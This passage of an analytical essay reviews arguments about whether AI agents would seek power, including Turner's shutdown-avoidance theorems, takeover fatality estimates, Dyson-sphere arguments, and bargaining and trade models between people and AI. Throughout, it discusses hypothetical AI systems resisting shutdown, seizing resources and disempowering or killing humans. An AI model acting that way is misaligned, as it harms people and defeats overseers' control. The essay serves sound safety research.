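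The same is true in the Bit Universe. If the other region has four million zeros instead of four, leaving people alone yields 2,000,000 and burning their bits yields 2,000,001. The gain is a tiny share of the total, but an agent that counts every 1 equally will still burn the human region to get it.

The reply holds only if the agent can strip Earth with machines it doesn't need elsewhere. If every machine is more useful in the asteroid belt, none is free to strip Earth. But that would protect people only while machines were scarce, and an agent with energy to spare can build more.

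The Sun is the most abundant resource nearby, and people depend on it. According to Jessica Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* (2025), it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. An AI that kept all its industry in space could still kill everyone by using up the sunlight.

In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI building a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures all its light. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so leaving a gap in the shell to keep Earth lit would reduce the energy the AI collects by that fraction. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. The gap would also take some engineering. Yudkowsky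 and Soares point out that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so the gap would have to move through the shell to keep pace with the planet, and the AI would have to aim the collectors' waste heat away from it.

Readers disputed the comparison in comments on the essay's LessWrong copy, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. One objected that humanity would be asking to keep something it already has. He imagined a founder whose company earns $77 a year. Arnault takes it over and expands it until it earns $170 billion, and the founder asks to keep receiving the $77 as a pension. The commenter thought the real Arnault would probably agree. That seems right, but Arnault would agree because he cares a little about founders who might starve. Yudkowsky argues that the size of the Solar System makes no difference to an AI that doesn't care at all. Size would hardly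 matter to an AI that did care either, because a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that already reaches Earth.

Yudkowsky also grants that his argument needs at least one AI that would use all the sunlight instead of stopping after a few gigawatts. His simpler reason for expecting one is that a company whose AI went off to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody would call it a failure and build another. He also expects training to produce utility functions with many parts, and thinks at least one part would probably have no limit. One such part is enough. If the agent with the capped goal also got 0.001 for every 1, without limit, it would score 2.002 by sparing the human region and 2.003 by burning it, so it would burn it. This argument is about goals that emerge by accident in training,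 so it has less force against a designer who could write the whole function.

### How much an AI would have to care

In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano replied that the size of the gain matters. He guessed that an AI could get between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people, and that keeping Earth livable would slow its expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year. Even a faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh a gain that small. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and Christiano noted that people would spend far more than that on the environment, or out of respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

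The example with four million zeros supports him. A bonus of slightly more than 1 for leaving people alone would save them, and 1 is about half a millionth of the agent's total. But the bonus has to exceed 1, because the agent could get 1 by using the human bits for something else. An agent that valued human survival at 0.5 would burn the region however large its total was. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that an AI won't spare the 800 gigawatts unless it prefers that to everything else it could do with them. So the two sides can agree on the arithmetic. They disagree about whether an AI's concern for people, if small compared with everything it could achieve, would still outweigh the next best use of Earth.

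Soares accepts that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to remake them to its own taste, much as the agent with a weight of 10 turned 1 0 1 into 1 1 1. His post is only about an AI that is truly indifferent. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, is closer to Christiano's view. Greenblatt agrees that indifferent AIs with all the power would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. He also thinks that sparing people would take less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources, and puts the chance that they would care at least slightly at perhaps 85 percent. Slight concern might still fail to protect people if the AIs were impatient, were racing each other, or never acted on such a minor priority. Allowing for that, he estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial growth would kill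 a large fraction of people after a takeover, and a 15 percent chance that it would kill everyone. These figures are guesses, and he calls the notes low-effort. One reader who followed the same reasoning put the chance of slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

This is mildly encouraging for a designer who can choose the AI's goal, because the concern they need to write into it could be small. But they would still have to specify what the AI should be concerned about. In a universe of seven bits, they can write 1 0 1. Nobody knows how to write the equivalent for Earth, and people don't want Earth to stay exactly as it is.

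### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares list several simplifications in their model, including that the agent finds the best of all possible plans, which they say amounts to assuming that it is more or less omniscient. They infer that a powerful system that only approximates this would very likely strip the same regions if it could work out how. But their model doesn't show how capable a real system would have to be before it started to do so.

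The agent also exists outside its universe, with no hardware in any region, so people can't switch it off and it can't gain intelligence by turning matter into computers for itself. Rules added by hand can allow for these possibilities, for instance by removing all the agent's useful actions once certain regions enter certain states, but the paper calls such rules ad hoc.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also admit that real space has no walls between regions. In their model, a factory in one region can't warm the region next door. This leaves out the by-products of rapid industrial growth, which Christiano thinks are a much more important danger than the Dyson sphere. The omission makes an indifferent agent look safer than it would be. In another respect the model may make the agent look more dangerous, because the people in the human region can't act. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*,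 objects to Greenblatt's estimates, arguing that humans would fight back and so are unlikely to die passively while industry grows around them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can treat resistance as one more thing the agent predicts about a region. Their model also allows the agent to trade with people, but only while it gains more by trading than by taking their resources.

The theorems rely on too many simplifications to prove that real AI systems would behave this way. *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* says the paper it explains proved instrumental convergence within a reasonable toy model. A commenter replied that someone still has to check how far the result depends on the model's details and how relevant the model is to reality, though he expected the result to hold across a wide range of similar models.

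Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a more thorough criticism in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He finds Theorems 1 and 2 plausible but unsurprising, since they cover agents that don't care about people, much as he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He argues that showing AI is likely to disempower humanity requires a result about a wide variety of agents, including those that care about people. Theorem 3 covers agents that care, but it shows only that they will sometimes move resources from one region to another, as any government does. It doesn't follow that they would take enough to disempower humanity.

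This is a fair objection to using the theorems as a forecast, since they don't show how common indifferent agents will be. (In later theorems, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to address how common power-seeking goals are.) The objection matters less to whether anyone has found a safe task. A task like filling a cauldron or curing a cancer doesn't include most of what people need, so an agent that pursues only that task is indifferent to those needs by construction.

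Thorstad also argues that the danger has easy remedies. Designers set the weight on the human region, and he thinks they could make it large so that resources would flow towards people. The example of 1 1 1 partly answers this, because a large weight helps only if the agent is counting what people value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim that human preferences are too complicated for a powerful agent to satisfy by accident, but they cite earlier work for this, and Thorstad is right that their theorems don't support it.

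His other remedies include bounded utilities, aversion to risk and moral rules that limit what the agent may do to reach its goal. These are consistent with the two ways out that Benson-Tilsen and Soares name: building something other than a maximiser, or giving a maximiser the right goals for the regions where people live. A cap is one form of bounded utility, and the table of capped goals suggests its limits.

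Thorstad's most specific proposal is for the agent to estimate the probability γ that people would judge an action not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by γ. In the first example, burning the human region would then be worth 3γ, compared with 2 for leaving it alone, so the agent would burn it only if γ were above two-thirds. But multiplying by γ offers little protection when the stakes are high. If burning the region were worth a thousand times as much as leaving it alone, the agent would burn it even if γ were just over 0.001. Thorstad's alternative is to have the agent ignore any action whose γ falls below a fixed threshold, however high its utility. Both methods require the agent to estimate γ correctly for plans that no person has ever considered. An agent that searches a huge number of plans for the highest score will tend to find plans whose γ it has overestimated.

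## How many goals really lead to seeking power

Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed what an agent would do with a region it doesn't care about, but not how many possible goals produce agents like that. The best-known attempt to count them is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019, presented at a conference in 2021). They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the environment, which is the reward the agent receives there. They fix the environment and ask what most reward functions would make the agent do.

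### Four places to end up

In a simplified version of their main example, an agent at a junction can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It can never come back. The left room has one spot where the agent can settle, and the right room has two. The agent wants the highest average reward over an endless future, so rewards along the way make no difference. It should head for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward.

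Suppose the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign them to the end states:

| Move | End states it leaves open | Assignments that make it the best move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shut down | 1 | 6 |
| Go left | 1 | 6 |
| Go right | 2 | 12 |

18 of the 24 reward functions give the agent a reason to stay on. This is because staying on can lead to three end states, while shutdown is only one. The example doesn't assume that the agent fears death.

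The general proof works by swapping rewards. Take any reward function that makes shutdown the best move, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for the left-hand spot. The new function makes going left the best move. Every function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, and no two of them share a partner, so shutdown can never be ahead in the count. Turner and colleagues define "most" to match. Staying on is better for most reward functions if, for every reward function R,

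permutations of R that strictly favour staying on ≥ permutations of R that strictly favour shutdown

where a permutation of R assigns the same rewards to different states. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most". The two numbers can be equal, and a permutation that makes both moves equally good counts for neither side.

A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthens the result. In the original example, at least three-quarters of the permutations of any reward function make it best to avoid shutdown, and the tendency is stronger in environments with more of these symmetries. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can reach thousands of end states, and the paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

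Turner and colleagues also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E means the average over reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of a single draw. The power of the right-hand room is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

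More power isn't always worth a detour. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take a route to a state with power 3/4 or one to a state with power 2/3. When rewards are chosen at random, the route to the less powerful state is the better choice two times in three.

The theorems cover agents that always know which state they are in and always act optimally, in environments with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues point out that few real tasks are like this and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they say the results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They have no formal account of when one agent's power comes at another's expense, and they only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022),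 extends the theory to learned behaviour.

### Where a bounded task falls in the count

If the coffee robot shuts down on the way to the café, the coffee never arrives, so the robot has a reason to stay on until it has made the delivery. After that, every end state in which the coffee stays on the desk is worth 1, whether the robot is off, waiting by the door or guarding the cup. Rearranging equal rewards changes nothing, so staying on and shutting down tie under every permutation. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't imply that the robot prefers staying on.

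Doubt breaks the tie, as it did for the broom, and gives the robot a reason to stay on and guard the cup. But that reason comes from this particular task, not from how many other reward functions would also favour staying on. A designer could reverse the preference by giving the robot a large enough bonus for shutting down after the delivery, even if a million permutations of the new reward function favoured staying on.

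The count is about goals that nobody has chosen. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to choose a good goal, but reply that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but the number of bad permutations doesn't show that specifying a good one is hard.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that this literature often runs together:

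- Power would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom argues that because power is useful, agents will pursue it. Thorstad objects that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. And few people who do pursue money or power want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the welfare of their people.

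An argument for catastrophe depends on the claim about disempowering humanity, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish it. One of them starts from the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. Thorstad replies that many wrong goals are harmless. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly, for example, wouldn't threaten anyone. To be a threat to humanity's control, an agent would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm.

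The score for a bounded task has a ceiling, so the task is unlikely to outweigh the harm to people. But an agent that maximised a score for coffee alone would give far too little weight to people. Thorstad doubts that capable systems will take their instructions so literally, and cites how language models already respond to badly worded goals.

He has three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. One is that it supports the wrong claim. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it was trying to. An agent that seeks power in Turner's sense is only putting itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

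Another objection is based on replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each might consist of counting a different number of sheep. In the example with two rooms, if Dreamland has ten states, it contains 10 of the 13 end states. With 13 different rewards, entering Dreamland is then the best move for 10/13 of the permutations. If the theorem predicts behaviour, engineers can make AI safe by adding enough harmless states. But if a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and treat them as one, we can infer little from the number of end states about what it will do, and we can no longer expect it to avoid shutdown just because shutdown is a single state.

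This objection seems strong to me if the permutations are meant to represent probabilities. A defender could reply that the outside world contains far more outcomes that really differ than any simulated flock does. That is probably true, but the reply replaces the count with a judgement about which differences matter to the agent, and that depends on the agent's goal.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was close to being one. If we add blackmail and murder as options, 18 of the 24 permutations make some crime his best option, yet he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent AI could reliably learn, even from imperfect training, that shutting itself down is better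 than disempowering humanity.

His opponents doubt that training is so reliable, and the theorem doesn't settle the question. Turner and colleagues say that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, so they don't claim to have measured how likely any goal is.

### Drawing a goal at random

Part of the argument for convergence holds even if goals are random, but less than Bostrom thought. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could go. He draws these numbers randomly and independently. They all have the same average, and each is as likely to fall above it as below it by any given amount. He then gives Sia a decision and asks what she would probably do.

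If the agent makes a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. The paper finds three biases when the agent has more options or makes a series of choices.

**Predictable actions.** Sia is more likely to choose an action that leaves less to chance. If an action leads to one world for certain, its expected utility is that world's number, which may be very high or very low. If an action could lead to many worlds, its expected utility is an average of their numbers and usually lies nearer the middle. When the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to

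√(Σ P(*W*)²)

where P(*W*) is the probability that the action leads to world *W*. This is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for four equally likely ones. The action with the widest spread has the best chance of coming out on top, though it also has the best chance of coming last. The bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, their chances are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

Suppose Sia is offered one prize a day, and taking a prize ends the game. On the first day, she compares that day's prize with the best of all the later ones, so she will probably wait. If there are ten prizes with equally distributed values, she waits nine times in ten.

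If Sia keeps her present desires, she will later pick whichever of two outcomes she now prefers. If she changes them, she will pick according to her new desires. Judged by her present desires, the first case is like getting the better of two random draws and the second is like getting a single draw, so the first turns out better two times in three. Keeping one's desires is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow supports, and *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this too, arguing that an agent doesn't act irrationally just by abandoning its goal.

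Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that Sia chooses an action more often than one time in *n* when she has *n* options. A person asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

He finds no general bias towards self-preservation. In one example, Sia can choose to stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If the game can last ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and only one of them stays safe from the start. An agent that picks a whole plan in advance and sticks to it is therefore much more likely to play. It is biased towards plans that may contain more choices, even when they risk its life.

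In comments on a draft, Gallow agrees that critics could object to his probability distribution over Sia's desires, but he asks which distribution they would use instead. The most doubtful assumption is that the values Sia assigns to different worlds are independent of each other. Real goals usually give similar worlds similar values. For example, an agent that wants a full cauldron wants it in every possible world that has a cauldron. When a commenter described a game in which early resources help later, Gallow said he didn't know whether the bias towards more choices or the bias against uncertainty would be stronger.

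The independence assumption is false for bounded tasks, and dropping it makes one of the biases he identifies much stronger. He assumes that Sia may care about anything, including which action she takes, so she may prefer an uncertain action to a certain one for its own sake. The broom cares only whether the cauldron is full, so it always picks the action that makes a full cauldron most probable. A mild tendency in a random agent becomes a fixed rule in an agent with a single simple task, and that rule led the broom to keep checking.

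Gallow describes a bounded task for which hoarding resources makes no sense. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology or taking apart the neighbours would delay her. He is right about this errand, because a resource is useless to her if it takes more time to acquire than it saves. But she would still harm people to save time, for example by driving through a crowd if that was quicker than going round it. And if her goal was to cure cancer as soon as possible, the work would take long enough for extra laboratories to save time overall.

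### When power predicts what an agent will do

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He also starts with a random agent but assumes less about it. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't need the utilities to be independent.

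In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree until it reaches an outcome. At each point, its power is the range of lotteries it can still choose from, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one branch offers everything another offers and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer it. If the larger branch extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can improve its chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, the agent is almost certain to prefer the larger branch. It would also accept some loss or a small enough risk to get there. Tarsney argues that survival, information and money come close to fitting this pattern, though money does so only with a good deal of idealisation.

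Gallow calls this kind of result uninteresting, since an ability with no drawbacks can't leave an agent worse off. Tarsney answers that the willingness to take risks makes the result informative, but he admits that in real choices, one branch rarely includes everything in another. Most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of branches and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to prefer. The proof uses four outcomes and compares two branches. The first branch lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other three equal odds. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

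| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can raise one outcome to 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to please: 1 for three outcomes, 0 for the fourth | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants to reach the one good outcome. Neither branch gives both agents more power than the other branch does.

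An agent with a bounded task can be easy or hard to satisfy. Once the broom has filled the cauldron, it is easy to satisfy because nearly everything that could happen leaves the cauldron full, so it seeks power mainly to prevent leaks and thefts. An AI that has to cure a cancer is hard to satisfy because few of the possible outcomes include a cure, so it seeks power to find new ways of succeeding. To predict how an AI would try to improve its chances, a designer needs to know which of these situations it is in.

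According to Tarsney, power is most useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of getting nearly all of it. Absolute power would let the agent bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected-utility maximiser could do better. Near-absolute power would be almost as attractive, and comparing different kinds of power would matter less because the agent would have nearly all of them. In a world with many strong competitors, where pursuing power is risky and rules out other options, such as a quiet private life, the theory may predict very little.

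He adds that an agent may not seek even near-absolute power if its prospects are already very good without it, or if it would have to give up too much to get it. This exception covers a task that is nearly certain to succeed, such as filling the cauldron, but not curing a cancer, where ordinary work may well fail. So to predict whether an AI will seek power, we need to know how much it could get, what it would have to risk, and how well it expects to do its task otherwise.

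An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, which gives every one of them absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer, he expects power to be at least partly zero-sum, but he leaves the formal question open.

He also says that the exact probability may not matter much for safety, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair reply to anyone who is reassured by a small bias. But it applies to an agent whose goals nobody knows, whereas a developer who gives an AI a bounded task at least tries to know its goal. Tarsney says it is also unclear whether aligning AI will be hard.

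### Defects, or features of having a goal

Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all ask how often a goal leads to power-seeking. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, asks what sort of thing an instrumental goal is, and concludes that developers should treat such goals as features to manage instead of faults they can remove.

Fourie starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An acorn grows into an oak because of what it is, but wood has no tendency of its own to become a bed. People impose that purpose on it, and the bed then has to be stable, roughly level and long enough to lie on. Aristotle calls this hypothetical necessity, meaning what is necessary to achieve a given end. Fourie argues that developers likewise impose ends on AI systems through training and deployment. If they reward long-term planning and then deploy the system where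 resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary, even though nobody asked for it.

Other instrumental behaviour may arise by accident, when separate causes meet. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, a user's request might combine with one of the system's capabilities in a way nobody foresaw. Fourie thinks developers can't eliminate either kind of behaviour by debugging, because it isn't the result of a bug, and that they should shape the system's goals, constraints and surroundings so that whatever means it adopts stay acceptable.

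This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that dangerous instrumental goals are permanent. If a system needs an instrumental goal only because of its final goal, that need goes away when the final goal changes. Fourie himself suggests having systems plan over shorter periods, so that they have less need to gather resources or protect themselves. That looks more like removing the problem than managing it. Any useful machine will still have some instrumental goals, but these can be harmless, such as a coffee robot's goal of getting a cup.

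Hypothetical necessity also fits bounded tasks less well than it seems to. It explains why an agent acquires what its task requires, but filling a cauldron requires very little. The broom causes trouble by pursuing things that its task doesn't require but that make success slightly more probable. Similarly, a bed needs legs but doesn't need a second bed in the next room in case the first one breaks. A machine that maximised the probability of somebody having a bed tonight would still build the second bed.

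## Whether trade or human leverage would protect people

A machine that wants a second bed could buy one instead of taking it from somebody's house. Like the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it would do so only while trading gained it more than taking. Other writers, including J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser, have hoped that an AI would gain more by trading with people than by displacing them, because fighting destroys things and dead people can't work. If they are right, an AI could be indifferent to people and still leave them alone, so a developer's choice of task would matter much less.

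### Contracts with an AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the company's, the company does best by shutting it down or retraining it, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks, meaning that it tries to disempower the other for good, or ignores the other:

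| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People ignore the AI | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000, when each could have had 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, since it already expects people to shut it down. A contract not to fight doesn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

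But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have seized. If both expect trade to last that long, each prefers to trade, provided it trusts the other to do the same. A side that expects an attack should still attack first. Salib and Goldstein think granting legal rights would help with this too, by showing the AI that people intend to trade.

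These sums assume that a gain in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the payoff from attacking a peaceful partner. The payoffs are only illustrative, and real gains from trade might be much larger. Still, the argument works only if the AI is very patient or gains a lot from each exchange.

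Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading see less religious conflict today. But the two groups hardly differed in ability. Their main claim is about AI systems of moderate power, which would risk a lot by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would make no difference to an AI that could win while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade.

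They expect few AI systems to be that powerful, and point out that war is wasteful. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than that. But suppose the AI would win 99 times in 100 and the war would destroy only 1 percent of resources. The AI could then expect 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent, from fighting, so it would accept peace only if people kept less than 2 percent. People could avoid war and still end up much poorer than they are now.

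### What human work would be worth

Salib and Goldstein think people could keep selling their work to an AI that was better at every job, because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less than others by doing it. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in fees, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, because it couldn't use the computing time it spent steering repair robots to search for primes. The economics writer Noah Smith has used the same reasoning to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs.

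Comparative advantage explains why Alice hires Betty, but it doesn't guarantee that Betty can live on her pay. Alice won't pay Betty more than the $500 it would cost her to do the return herself. If Alice learns to do it in one minute, she will pay at most $16.67 for Betty's hour of work. If Alice can also bill $30,000 an hour by then, the limit goes back up to $500. An AI that gets better at the jobs people do will therefore pay less for their work, unless the value of its own best work rises just as fast.

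Betty may get even less, because other accountants want the job. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

Betty's standard of living also depends on prices. An AI that is short of computer chips but has plenty of energy can easily pay people in energy. But if it is short of energy, every worker uses up energy that the AI could put to better use itself. Salib and Goldstein agree that it would then have an incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve, and Smith makes a similar exception. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work, though they were presumably still better at some jobs than at others.

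### A peaceful bargain can leave people poorer

Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war, while Mohseni compares peace with life before AI. In his model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x*, and their payoff is

1 − e^(−*sx*)

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have all the resources and *s* is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises *s* by giving them better technology, and they can then get the same payoff from a share of 1/*s*. If *s* is 4, they need a quarter of the resources.

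The AI uses its share, 1 − *x*, to pursue a goal of its own. With people's help it produces κ(1 − *x*), where κ is its capability. It gets this help only if *x* is large enough to sustain human labour and institutions. Otherwise it produces θκ(1 − *x*), where θ is its independence, which is 0 if it can produce nothing without people and 1 if it doesn't need them.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people and they have no way to hurt it. If it keeps all the resources and works alone, it produces θκ. It gains by cooperating only if

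κ(1 − *x*) > θκ, which means *x* < 1 − θ

Since people need more than a quarter to be better off than before, a bargain can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.75. If sustaining human labour took 40 percent of the resources, θ would have to be below 0.6. The table shows the most that people could get if a tenth of the resources, or less, was enough to keep them working:

| AI's independence (θ) | Upper limit on people's share | Human payoff at that limit (0.63 before AI) |
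| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Capability cancels out of the inequality, so an AI that became a thousand times more capable but no more independent would have the same limit. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people, as well as what they can do.

People may get much less than the limit, even from an AI that can produce nothing without them. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or acts faster, it will offer them only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have if talks broke down, whichever is more. If a breakdown would halve their pre-AI payoff, and they can keep working on 5 percent of the resources, they end up with about 0.32. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A bargain that benefited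 both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but an AI that didn't care about people agreed to one in only 37 percent. Both percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities.

### The power to do damage

People would have a stronger position if they could hurt the AI when bargaining failed. Let γ be the damage they could do, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full productivity. As long as the share people need is enough to keep them working, the AI will accept a bargain that leaves them better off than before if

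share people need < 1 − θ + γ

If θ is 1 and people need a quarter, they have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of the AI's potential output. Salib and Goldstein mention one possible method, a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI values if the AI took over. But a fixed threat gets weaker as the AI becomes more productive. The ability to destroy 30 units of output is enough against an AI that could produce 100, where γ is 0.3, but not against one that could produce 1,000, where γ is 0.03. In this situation the AI would also be better off without people, so it would have a reason to disarm them.

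Whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as its chips, also has leverage, but other people may not benefit. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5 percent of the population with this control stay better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. The rest already depend on the AI caring about them when θ is 0.5. The groups differ because he assumes the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict.

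Mohseni assumes, without proof, that a more capable AI will be more independent, bargain harder and be able to do people more harm, while the damage people can do becomes small compared with its output. He says AI would no longer depend on people once it could do all human work and robots could run the supply chain for computing. But economists have suggested that new tasks for people may keep appearing, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks people will keep an advantage because they care about one another. In that case θ might never reach 1. Growth would also help. If *s* rose to 100, people would need only 1 percent of the resources, and trade could support them until θ reached 0.99, provided that 1 percent was enough to keep them working. Mohseni accepts this but notes that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only so far.

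### How much the AI would have to care

When an AI neither needs people nor fears them, they can stay as well off as before only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents this with a number α, the AI's alignment, and gives the AI the payoff

(1 − α) × (its own output) + α × (human payoff)

If people need a quarter of the resources, leaving them that quarter reduces the AI's output by κ/4 and gives them a payoff of 0.63. This is worthwhile for the AI only if α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κ/4.

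| Capability (κ) | α must be above |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.9975 |

These are minimums. An AI with κ at 100 that also has all the bargaining power needs an α of about 0.985. The numbers depend on the units for the two payoffs, but for any fixed units, the required α approaches 1 as κ grows.

This result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which he also assumes. It holds that as the AI becomes more capable, the value of extra resources to it grows without limit relative to their value to people. This is false for a bounded task. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 1 to the broom, and taking people's quarter of the resources would raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 1. By the same reasoning, the broom would leave them that quarter if α was above about 0.0016. If taking the quarter would instead raise an AI's chance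 of curing a cancer from 0.6 to 1, α would have to be above 0.39. However capable the AI became, it could never gain more than 1, so this threshold could never exceed 0.61. Similarly, in Mohseni's calculations for cases where the AI had high independence and bargaining power and conflict would be very costly for people, the median α required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with capability, and 0.51 if it didn't.

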